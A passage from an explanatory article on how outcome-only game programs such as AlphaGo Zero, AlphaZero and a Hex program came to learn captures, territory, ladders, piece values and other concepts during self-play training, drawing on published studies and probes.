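Part of the guarantee carries over to two-player games. If White's strategy is fixed, White is part of Black's environment, so a potential-based reward leaves Black's best replies unchanged. The same holds for White when Black's strategy is fixed. Two strategies that were best replies to each other therefore remain so, and perfect play does not change.

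A bonus for captures with no penalty for losses can change the game. If each player earns 0.01 for every stone captured and each captures six, their rewards add up to 0.12 instead of zero. Black and White both gain from trading captures, even though only one of them can win. The programmer can make the players fully opposed again by subtracting 0.01 for each stone a player loses. But capturing six stones is still worth 0.06, as much as raising the chance of winning by three percentage points.

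The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly or in what order a learner improves. A potential based on material rewards a capture immediately, long before the game ends, so it can bring material into a program's play earlier. In simple learners that store a separate estimate for every move in every position, using a potential has exactly the same effect as adding it to the starting estimates, which is similar to giving KnightCap its starting piece values. However, KnightCap evaluated all positions with one weighted sum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its starting values would eventually stop mattering. The version that started from a full set of hand-tuned weights peaked at 2632, against 2575 for the one that started with piece values alone, but Baxter and colleagues call those figures very noisy and leave the question open.

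## AlphaGo Zero: the order in which it learned Go

KnightCap's trial without sensible piece values was too short to show whether it would have found good ones, but AlphaGo Zero trained from random weights for millions of games. Silver and colleagues published samples of its play from several points in that training. These samples roughly show the order in which an outcome-only program learns Go.

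### Three games from three days

Over the three-day run of 4.9 million games, the only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

Silver and colleagues illustrate AlphaGo Zero's progress with the first 80 moves of three self-play games. The game counts below are estimates that assume a steady pace of self-play.

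| Hours of training | Games played so far | Description by Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 200,000 | Greedy capturing, "much like a human beginner" |
| 19 | about 1.3 million | The fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory |
| 70 | about 4.8 million | Several battles and a complicated ko fight, ending in a half-point win for White |

Influence is the effect of stones on nearby areas that neither player has enclosed yet. In a ko fight, the players take turns making threats elsewhere before they can recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a position.

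Many people learn Go in a similar order, with captures first and territory later. But the descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of three sample games. They picked these from millions and knew how long the program had trained before each one. They do not report, for example, how many stones the program captured per game at each stage, which would show whether the samples were typical. The first two samples are 16 hours apart, so the program could have started playing for territory at any point between them.

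The half-point win at 70 hours is weak evidence about the objective. The program was playing itself, so a close game would be unsurprising even if each side had been trying to score as many points as possible.

The evidence on corner sequences is firmer, because Silver and colleagues counted them across the self-play games. Go players learn the standard sequences, called joseki, as fair exchanges for both sides. The researchers recorded when five joseki common in professional play first appeared in training. A first appearance could be an accident, and the plotted frequencies of all five stayed below half a percent.

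The corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has claimed with one stone. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation that they had not known.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

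### Why capturing comes first

Early in training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, although it received no credit for them. The most likely explanation is that captures decide most games between very weak players. Silver and colleagues do not test this, but it fits how the program played and scored its games.

At the start of training, both sides play almost at random. Earlier Go programs had a built-in rule against filling one's own eyes, but AlphaGo Zero could play any legal move, including filling its own eyes. Even a group with two eyes is then unsafe, because its owner may fill them, and large groups die often. Capturing 20 stones removes 20 points from the opponent and opens up 20 empty points for the capturing side, a swing of up to 40 points, compared with a komi of 7.5.

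Human players usually agree at the end of a game to remove stones that cannot escape capture. In training, AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply without such an agreement and which counts every stone still on the board. The program therefore had to capture doomed stones before the game ended, or they would count for the opponent.

Territory matters less at this stage because neither player can defend it. Suppose White can either capture eight black stones that would otherwise survive or enclose 20 empty points that the players would otherwise split evenly. If White plays almost at random, it might keep an area it surrounds in 55% of games and lose it to Black in the rest. Enclosing the 20 points then improves White's margin by 20 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 2 points on average. The capture takes eight points from Black for certain, and the vacated points add 8 × (0.55 −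 0.45) = 0.8 on average, for a total of 8.8.

| Player | Chance of keeping a surrounded area | Average gain from capturing 8 stones | Average gain from enclosing 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random | 55% | 8.8 | 2 |
| Competent | 95% | 15.2 | 18 |

The move the network judges better can change during training while the objective stays the same. For example, the network might first learn from the results that the side with more stones usually wins, so the search comes to favor captures. As the players get better at defending their areas, territory becomes a better predictor of the result, and the network's estimates shift towards it.

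In Smith's random chess games, players with extra material often failed to win, since a player with an extra queen still has to find checkmate. In Go, stones on the board count as points at the end, so even a very weak player benefits from a capture.

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, but possibly for a different reason. A beginner who has just played capture Go may treat capturing as the goal. AlphaGo Zero used captures to predict the winner, and they probably predicted it well in the games it had seen so far. When it took stones that a strong player would have left alone, it was overestimating how much the captures improved its chances of winning.

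Self-play does not automatically teach a program to value territory. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu et al., 2025) examines a program that solves problems in which one side must save a group of stones. Its network learned from 2.5 million self-play games that ended as soon as the key stones were permanently safe or captured. In one problem, the program saved its group by sacrificing two stones and living in a small space. The textbook lists that move as a failure because another move saves the group with more territory. The program's objective was only survival, so the extra territory made no difference. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about territory because territory helped to decide whether it won.

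### Learning backwards from the end

A broader theory is that programs like AlphaGo Zero learn the end of the game before the beginning. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ELF OpenGo*, using their own reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Their main run used 2,000 graphics processors for about 16 days and produced roughly 20 million self-play games.

According to the theory, a search guided by a random network has reliable information only in the last few moves, when it can reach finished games and count the score. Training on those results improves the estimates for slightly earlier positions. The search can then use these estimates from further back, and the process repeats until the improvement reaches the opening.

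To test this, the researchers took moves from self-play games and checked how often the network chose the same move as an earlier version of their program, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They measured agreement separately for moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180. Agreement on the opening moves lagged behind, which the researchers traced to overfitting early in training. Agreement on the middle and late moves improved at nearly the same rate.

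Facebook AI Research (2019), where the team worked, announced the program as learning "in the opposite direction of human players". The measurements show only a weak trend in that direction, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. The measurements also stop at move 180, when many games still have an endgame to play. The theory predicts that the program learns the last few moves first, so this test could have missed that early learning.

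### Ladders

Silver and colleagues list many ideas that AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself, including capturing races, good shape and endgame play. They were surprised that it understood ladders, which people learn early, only "much later in training". They do not say at what hour this happened or how they judged it.

In a ladder, the chase runs diagonally until the defender's stones reach the edge and are captured. If the defender already has a stone in the path, the chased stones connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether the first move is good.

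Tian and colleagues measured how well their program handled ladders. They had entered an earlier version on CGOS, an online server where Go programs play each other, and collected 100 games containing ladders. They took the position from each game where the ladder was decisive and added its rotations and reflections, making eight versions of each. Then they tested networks from different points in the training run and plotted how often each made a mistake.

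The mistake rate fluctuated a lot. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, stayed constant. It rose after the researchers reduced the learning rate, then fell again. Raising the number of simulations per move from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced mistakes, but the program still made them late in training.

The network developed other skills long before its ladder play stabilized. Its agreement with professional players' moves levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 training batches, roughly 8% of the way through the run.

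The 100 positions are difficult cases, so the mistake rate does not show how often the program would misplay a ladder in an ordinary game. Testing eight versions of each position also gives less evidence than testing 800 separate ladders would. The program also had trouble in some of its 20 real games against professionals, where it used about 80,000 simulations per move. Its estimate of its winning chances suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not hold on to the advantage, and the program won.

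### Why ladders take so long

One cause is the length of the sequence. Facebook AI Research points out that even if the search gives each correct move a high probability, it is unlikely to find all of them in a row. At 90% per move, the chance of getting 30 moves right is about 4%, and at 99% it is about 74%.

This calculation overstates the difficulty, since MCTS concentrates its simulations on moves that look good. But each simulation adds only one new position to the tree, so reading a 40-move ladder to the end takes at least 40 simulations along the same line. Until the search gets there, it relies on the network's estimates, and the network is bad at judging ladders. A person knows that each reply is forced and can follow the diagonal by eye to see whether a stone is in the way.

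This problem has little to do with the objective, because a program maximising points or captured stones would have to read the same sequence with the same search.

The design of the network is another cause. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network combined information from neighborhoods of 3 × 3 crossings, so information could move one crossing per layer. The three-day network had 39 such layers, and the board is only 18 steps from edge to edge, so information about a distant stone could reach the start of a ladder. The network still had to learn to follow the path step by step.

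Each layer of the network has its own filters, which it applies everywhere on the board. A network that has learned to follow a ladder for five steps therefore does not automatically know how to follow it for ten. This fits Facebook AI Research's suggestion that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training. Tian and colleagues similarly suspect that convolutional networks memorise specific ladder situations because their structure does not suit the general pattern. Other researchers had the same worry and designed diagonal filters with ladders in mind (*Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019).

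The best evidence for this explanation comes from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had some of its blocks replaced with transformer blocks, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The convolutional network recognised ladders with 59.15% accuracy, and the mixed network with 80.01%. The training data were the same, so the difference comes from the design. Neither network learned from self-play, so a convolutional network can struggle with ladders even when it learns from human games.

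The shortage of examples probably matters too. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that ladders mostly appear on the board in games between weak amateurs, although players at every level consider them. Strong players can see how a ladder would end, so the one who would lose it usually plays elsewhere. As a self-play program improves, its games may therefore contain fewer complete ladders.

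A program could also get stuck with a wrong evaluation. If the network wrongly predicts that a certain kind of ladder fails for the attacker, the program will rarely start one, so it will rarely see the result that would correct the mistake. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its move probabilities during training to help it try unlikely moves. But after the first 30 moves of a game, it always played the move that the search had visited most.

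Neither Silver and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report how many ladders their programs played, so the size of this effect is unknown. A possible remedy is to start some training games from unusual positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, which stores positions from past games or searches and begins new games from them. Go-Exploit learned from fewer games than AlphaZero and played better in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, but those results measure overall strength, not skill at ladders. A program that played for points would have a similar shortage of ladders, because losing a ladder also loses points.

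Of these explanations, only the lack of direct feedback concerns the objective. Facebook AI Research notes that its program, unlike a person, has no stronger player to point out its mistakes. A reward for captured stones would arrive at the end of the ladder, perhaps 150 moves before the end of the game. It might well speed up learning, although it would give no feedback on the earlier moves in the ladder.

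AlphaGo Zero's feedback about life and death and about territory was as indirect as its feedback about ladders, yet it was using both by the 19-hour sample. The lack of direct feedback may have slowed all of its learning, but it doesn't explain why ladders in particular came so late. Wu's KataGo, which gets extra feedback from predicting the owner of each point, still receives ladder information as an input.

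AlphaGo Zero's feedback on individual moves comes mostly from the search's visit counts. In one run, Tian and colleagues mistakenly divided the weight on the policy part of the loss by 362, so the network learned mainly from game results. It still reached roughly the level of a strong amateur, but further progress was extremely slow. The search is unreliable in long ladders, so its visit counts there may be no better than the network's first guess. The network then has little to learn from them, whatever the final reward.

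Difficulty with ladders is not specific to programs that learn from wins and losses. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) compared a network that learned by copying people with one trained by reinforcement learning, looking for Go concepts in each network's internal activity. Of the four board patterns tested, ladders were by far the hardest to detect in both networks, but they were easier to detect in the one trained by reinforcement learning. The network that copied people also often misplayed ladders. If the outcome-only objective were the main cause of this difficulty, that network should handle ladders better. The two networks may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play is better for learning ladders.

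Engineers had got round the problem in the 2016 version of AlphaGo by including special ladder features in its input. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program used no hand-engineered features, so it had to learn ladders itself. Later programs still struggled with them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) lists ladders among the known failures of Go programs, which have trouble telling when a capture or an escape will work, especially early in the game. The board is emptier then, so a ladder can run further. In 2025, Shih and colleagues still gave ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes as an example of the flaws in programs trained this way, citing the 2019 result rather than a newer measurement.

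## AlphaZero in chess and Hex: when material and other concepts appeared

The evidence about the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go comes mostly from a few sample games and counts of corner sequences. Researchers could study learning in more detail in chess, because programmers had already written formulas for human ideas such as king safety for programs like Stockfish. Thomas McGrath, Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and Google, used these formulas to track what AlphaZero's network learned during training. Their study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, appeared as a preprint in 2021 and was revised in 2022. The two versions place some of the changes at different points in training.

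AlphaZero trained on chess for a million steps, starting from random weights. Each step adjusted the network using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games, in which the program ran 800 simulations per move. As in Go, it received no reward for captures. In 80% of the games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the program had relatively little practice at finishing won games.

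### Reading concepts from the network

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. The rule can be as simple as giving 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or as complicated as Stockfish's score for king safety. They took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

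A concept probe tests whether the network's internal activity contains a concept. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers for every position. The researchers collected positions from 100,000 human games and recorded these numbers, z, at one layer. They then looked for weights w and a constant b that made this sum match the concept as closely as possible:

estimate = w · z + b

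The fitting also penalised large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer's activity. The researchers then scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not used. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the probe did no better than always giving the concept's average or, for yes-or-no concepts, guessing.

They repeated this for every concept, at every layer, for versions of the network saved throughout training. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the board input and to the untrained network, because some concepts are available before any training. For example, the input has a separate map for each type of piece, so a probe can compute a player's piece count from it.

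Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for a position from the network's activations. The probe score for this concept started to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Probe scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network was looking ahead a little without the search.

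Simple concepts did not always come first. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which studies a different chess network, notes that AlphaZero's network represented the bishop pair most clearly only very late in training. Having both bishops is much easier to define than king safety, but it usually affects the result only slightly, which may be why the network took longer to represent it clearly.

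### Fitting the value output

A probe can show that the network contains information about material, but not whether that information affects its estimate of who will win. To examine this, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the network's value output v from human concepts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, and w is a list of their weights. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, the same range as v. For each saved version of AlphaZero, the researchers chose the weights that brought the formula closest to that version's estimates on 100,000 positions.

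They began with piece counts only, using the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.2, a rook 1.0 and a queen 1.8, and b is zero. These weights are made up, but they show how the formula works:

| Lead | Weighted sum | Estimated v |
|---|---|---|
| One pawn | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| One rook | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| One queen | 1.8 | 0.95 |
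| A queen and a rook | 2.8 | 0.99 |

The rook's weight is five times the pawn's, so in this example a rook is worth five pawns. The last row shows that an extra rook adds little for a player who is already a queen ahead.

The piece values fitted to AlphaZero's evaluations settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps. Beal and Smith's program had also learned sensible piece values from self-play, but it used its five numbers directly to choose moves. AlphaZero's network has no single number for a rook, so the fitted value describes how much an extra rook raises v, the network's evaluation, on average across positions from human games.

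The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader concepts: material, king safety, threats, mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), space (how many safe squares there are near the centre) and imbalance (how combinations of pieces compare). They put all six on a common scale to compare their weights. The table combines these results with the changes in piece values and openings.

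| Training steps | Share of the run | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | Material and space weights first differ reliably from zero (2022 version) |
| After 8,000 | 0.8% | King safety, threats and mobility weights first differ reliably from zero (2022 version) |
| 16,000 | 1.6% | The value output begins to use material (2021 preprint) |
| 25,000–60,000 | 2.5–6% | Standard openings replace nearly random ones |
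| From 32,000 | 3.2% | King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight |
| 128,000 | 12.8% | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

The two versions differ most on space. The preprint describes it as emerging late with a comparatively low weight. In the 2022 version, which averages three training runs and adds error bars, it appears alongside material at 2,000 steps. Both could be right, because a weight can be reliably above zero and still be tiny. The evidence is therefore stronger that material became important first than that it had an effect first.

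McGrath and colleagues think it plausible that a program would learn what pieces are worth before it learns that mobile pieces are better. Material may also come early because counting pieces takes very little calculation, whereas Stockfish's king safety score combines the attackers near the king, the pawns sheltering it and several other factors. Another possible reason is that a weak player can benefit from an extra rook sooner than from an exposed enemy king, which takes an accurate attack to exploit. Territory in Go is likewise worth little to a player who cannot defend it. The study did not test either explanation.

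### Kramnik reads the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, compared versions of AlphaZero from four points in a single training run. He received a sample of 100 games for each pairing and wrote down his impressions before he saw the other results.

| Versions (training steps) | Later version's record | Kramnik's main observation |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions |
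| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better when material is unequal |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version is much better at judging which attacks will succeed |

The last record, as printed, adds up to only 80 games.

Kramnik's observations follow the same order as the fitted weights, with material first and then king safety. They are useful because they come from the games, while the weights come from the network. But Kramnik described the games in the terms that strong players use, so he was unlikely to report a difference that chess players have no name for. Each pairing also shows only what improved between two versions, so the version at 32,000 steps may have understood a good deal about king safety and still lost to one that understood more.

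AlphaZero seems to have used material to predict the winner rather than pursuing it for its own sake. The version at 64,000 training steps sometimes gave up material for a long-term attack, which a program that pursued material for its own sake would have little reason to do. The version at 32,000 steps tended to underestimate these attacks, while the version at 128,000 steps could accept some of the sacrifices, defend well and win with the extra material. As it trained, AlphaZero seems to have learned when extra pieces would not be enough to win and changed its predictions accordingly.

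### Tactics and positional play

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short sequences that win material or force checkmate, while positional play aims at advantages that may matter only many moves later.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this to search depth. An untrained network gives every move about the same probability, so the simulations spread thinly. If each position has 25 legal moves, 800 simulations spread evenly would cover the 625 combinations of a move and a reply, and little more. If the network concentrates on three moves in each position, the same 800 simulations can look five moves ahead and start on the sixth. Positional advantages would thus become visible only after the network had learned which moves to ignore.

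To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones, all equal according to theory. Versions of AlphaZero played 1,000 games from each set at about one second per move.

| Versions (training steps) | Openings | Later version's wins, draws and losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3%, 13.6%, 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 76.6%, 22.2%, 1.2% | 343 |
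| 64,000 v 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7%, 33.8%, 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | Positional | 37.8%, 58.4%, 3.8% | 123 |

In both pairings, the later version gained more in the tactical openings, but only by 22 and 29 Elo points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that tactical skill came first, but it is arguably weaker than that and doesn't settle the order. If tactical skill came first, positional gains should catch up later, but the tactical gain was still larger in the second pairing. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which can make an equal improvement in skill look smaller.

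### First moves in training and in history

White has 20 possible first moves in chess. The most common in human games is 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. The usual alternative, 1. d4, does the same with the pawn in front of the queen.

McGrath and colleagues compared the first moves that AlphaZero's policy output favored during training with those in recorded human games. They measured how spread out the choices were by their entropy in bits. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to choosing among 2ᴴ moves with equal probability.

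| Player | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | about 7 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | about 3.7 |

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied over training, the opposite of the trend in recorded human games. Nearly all the early human games begin with 1. e4, and players only gradually took up 1. d4 and more flexible first moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 moves about equally likely and dropped most of the bad ones. At the end of training it still spread its choices more widely than modern grandmasters do, though part of that spread comes from randomness deliberately added to its training games.

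For the first 25,000 steps the probabilities of the opening moves stayed close to uniform, and then AlphaZero adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4 within about 30,000 steps. The four most popular human replies to 1. e4 started with 20% of the probability, the uniform share for four moves out of 20, and had 80% by about step 60,000. This happened around the time material became important to the value output, so McGrath and colleagues suspect that the program needed to learn piece values before it could tell a good opening from a bad one.

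AlphaZero's later preferences depended partly on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Black can reply with the Berlin defense, a knight move, or with the traditional pawn move 3...a6. People long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two of four AlphaZero training runs gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave 3...a6 more than 85%. Many players now consider the moves equally good, so game results give a run little reason to switch once it has settled on one of them.

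The human database records how a community's theory of openings developed, partly through fashion and published analysis, but it cannot show how an individual learns. It contains only 135 games from before 1800, and most of its players were relatively strong for their time. They presumably knew that a rook is worth more than a bishop, since even beginners learn this. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's record, by contrast, follows a single player and includes its beginner games.

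Like individual beginners, AlphaZero relied on material early, but after that the two are hard to compare. The Steps Method teaches castling one lesson before profitable exchanges, and weaker players online bring their queens out early to attack the king, so people start thinking about kings at about the same time as they learn to count pieces. King safety came later for AlphaZero, partly because the study measured a much more demanding idea than "castle early".

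### Stockfish's concepts and AlphaZero's

The probes and the fitted weights show correlations. A king safety probe would do fairly well even if the network had learned only to count the pieces near the enemy king, because exposed kings usually have attackers nearby. McGrath and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to change one concept without changing others. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, the player cannot remove the attack on the queen without altering other features of the position.

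Stockfish 8 is also only one version of human chess knowledge, and parts of it reflect its programmers' judgement. Threats, as Stockfish defines them, became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as training progressed, then harder. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. We can't tell from a low probe score whether the network used the information and then discarded it, stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect, or came to judge material differently from Stockfish.

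Disagreements between the two programs sometimes have a clear cause. The researchers examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this, because its search always follows such exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's simulations may stop partway through one, so its network has to account for the capture.

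Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that don't appear in human games. They describe the result of the game as the program's terminal goal and captures as instrumental goals that help in particular positions. In one of their examples, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues consider this the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Four leading grandmasters got better at finding such moves after studying examples, so people can learn at least some of these ideas.

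The exact step numbers are specific to this training setup. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaced the network that generated its self-play games, and McGrath and colleagues say that a faster or slower schedule would change when standard openings appear. They studied only the settings that produced the strongest play. The probe results held up in a second training run, and the 2022 value fits cover three runs. These repeats are enough to rule out a single lucky run but provide little evidence about other networks.

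More recent work has mostly used similar methods to study other questions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that six human concepts became harder to read in the deeper layers of a chess network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) followed Stockfish's concepts through the layers of another network, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) examined how a network imitates players of different strengths, using 40 of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues studied. None of these measures the order of learning during self-play. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did follow concepts through training and found that two concepts related to planning mostly appeared within the first fifth of the run, but its agent did not learn by self-play, so the comparison is loose.

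### Hex, a game without a score

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with a chain of pieces, and White wins by connecting the left and right edges. The game has no captures, draws or margin of victory, so an outcome-only objective includes everything the rules reward.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. With 64 simulations per move, it won 92% of games as Black against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of this size. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play, so Jones's program was strong but still made mistakes.

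The researchers chose nine patterns that Hex players consider important. The simplest is the bridge, formed by two pieces of the same color with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other. Six more patterns help a player to connect, including ladders, which resemble those in Go. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are cells where players should avoid moving. A piece of either color in a dead cell cannot affect the result.

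The first of two kinds of test measured what the program had learned by using probes on about 2,500 computer-generated boards for each pattern. The researchers also trained probes on copies of the boards with the cells scrambled the same way each time, which make no sense as Hex positions, and subtracted the accuracy of these probes from that of the original ones.

The second kind of test checked the program's moves. For a bridge, the researchers built boards where White was about to break Black's only connection and complete a winning chain, so Black had to answer in the right cell or lose. They used 100 boards per pattern. For dead and captured cells, they let the program play both sides to the end of the game and counted a failure if it ever filled such a cell.

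By the end of training, the program could use all seven helpful patterns to win. Its performance began to improve about halfway through. The full program, with search, improved before the network alone did. Results for both the moves and the probes levelled off near the end.

AlphaZero's moves in Hex also improved before the probes' accuracy did. The search can find that a bridge move wins by trying it, even if the network gives that move a low probability. As the network learns to match the search, probes can gradually detect the pattern in its activity. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess network without the search, so the full program may have protected its king, for instance, somewhat earlier than the network's weights suggest.

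Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order in which the patterns appeared. Simple and complicated patterns developed in parallel, at about the same time as the network learned which cells are adjacent. Jones's network had to learn adjacency because it has no built-in map of the board. Plaat describes self-play as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard, because the program always faces an opponent of its own strength. This is compatible with the finding of Lovering and colleagues, since the opponent can get steadily stronger while the program learns several patterns at once.

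The Hex program may also have learned the patterns in an order that the tests did not show. Every helpful pattern appeared in a position where the player had to stop an opponent who was about to win, and the researchers acknowledge that a program could pass by learning only to block such threats. It would then start passing all the tests at the same time. The patterns are also all ways of making connections, so they differ from each other much less than material differs from king safety.

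Chess and Hex look more alike when both are studied with probes. Many chess probes also started to improve at about the same time, around 32,000 training steps. The clearer sequence of concepts in chess comes from the fitted weights and Kramnik's reading, and the Hex study has no equivalent of either.

### Why the program wasted moves

In about 25% of the test games on dead and captured cells, the fully trained program still filled a cell that could not affect the result. One such move was enough to fail a game, so the share of pointless moves was presumably much smaller.

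One possible reason is that the program did not recognise these cells, since the probes found dead and captured cells less clearly represented than the other patterns. Another reason, given by Lovering and colleagues, is that the objective rewards only winning, with no penalty for taking longer, so all winning moves look almost equally good to the program.

In one example, Black can win immediately by filling one cell, or can play another cell that forms a bridge and guarantees a win on the next turn. MoHex fills the first cell because its programmers gave it a rule to do so. The learned program usually preferred the bridge. In another position, Black already had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98. In 49 of 100 games continued from there, the program took more moves than it needed.

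These moves resemble slack moves in Go, except that in Hex they lose no points. They also make it harder to test what a program has learned. When Lovering and colleagues removed the opponent's threat, the program passed fewer of the tests, because it could win without using the bridge. A program that doesn't use a pattern might not have learned it, or might not need it yet.

Samuel had solved a version of this problem in checkers by reducing the score slightly for each move of look-ahead. If a win lost 1% of its value per turn, finishing the game at once would be worth 1, and the bridge, which needs two more turns, would be worth 0.98. Jones's program had no such reduction, so both moves were equally good under its objective.

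## AlphaGo: points given away when ahead

Wasted moves did not hurt Jones's Hex program, but a Go program that plays only to win can lose much of its lead by the end of the game. AlphaGo made this behavior famous, although Go programs had already played this way for about ten years.

### From average scores to win counts

The first Go programs with Monte Carlo tree search had no neural network to evaluate positions. Instead, they finished the game from a given position many times with more or less random moves. Each of these runs is called a playout or rollout, and the programmer had to decide what to record from it.

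Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone recorded the score at first. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports 100-game matches on a 9 × 9 board. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen.

Programmers soon switched to counting wins, because a high average score can hide a poor chance of winning. In this made-up example, a program has run playouts after two candidate moves:

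| Move | Playout results | Average score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins by 40 in 40%, loses by 5 in 60% | +13 | 40% |
| B | Wins by 2 in 90%, loses by 10 in 10% | +0.8 | 90% |

A program that averages scores plays A, but A's big wins may come from playouts in which random moves let a large group die that a competent opponent would save.

MoGo, one of the programs that counted wins, was the first to reach dan (master) level on the 9 × 9 board. Gelly and Silver, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, credit this to two additions to its search. Coulom's matches came before the switch, so neither set of results isolates the effect of counting wins. The best evidence is programmers' general experience. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a 2017 Go forum discussion that included Spight and Novack, a participant posting as lightvector wrote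 that programmers had found maximising wins "better by far" than maximising any measure of expected points.

The change affected how the programs played. By the time of Coulom's later slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, Crazy Stone was stronger than conventional programs on the full board. The slides put one of its games under the heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

### AlphaGo's endgames

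Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo was rewarded only for the result of a game, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). During a game, it evaluated each new position by giving equal weight to the value network's forecast of the winner and the result of a single fast playout. Neither took account of the winning margin.

AlphaGo often had a large lead in winning chances long before the endgame. In its third game against Lee Sedol in 2016, its estimate of its winning chances rose from 59% at move 28 to 72% at move 48 and 84% at move 84, according to *AlphaGo*, a set of University of Alberta course notes. Lee resigned after move 176.

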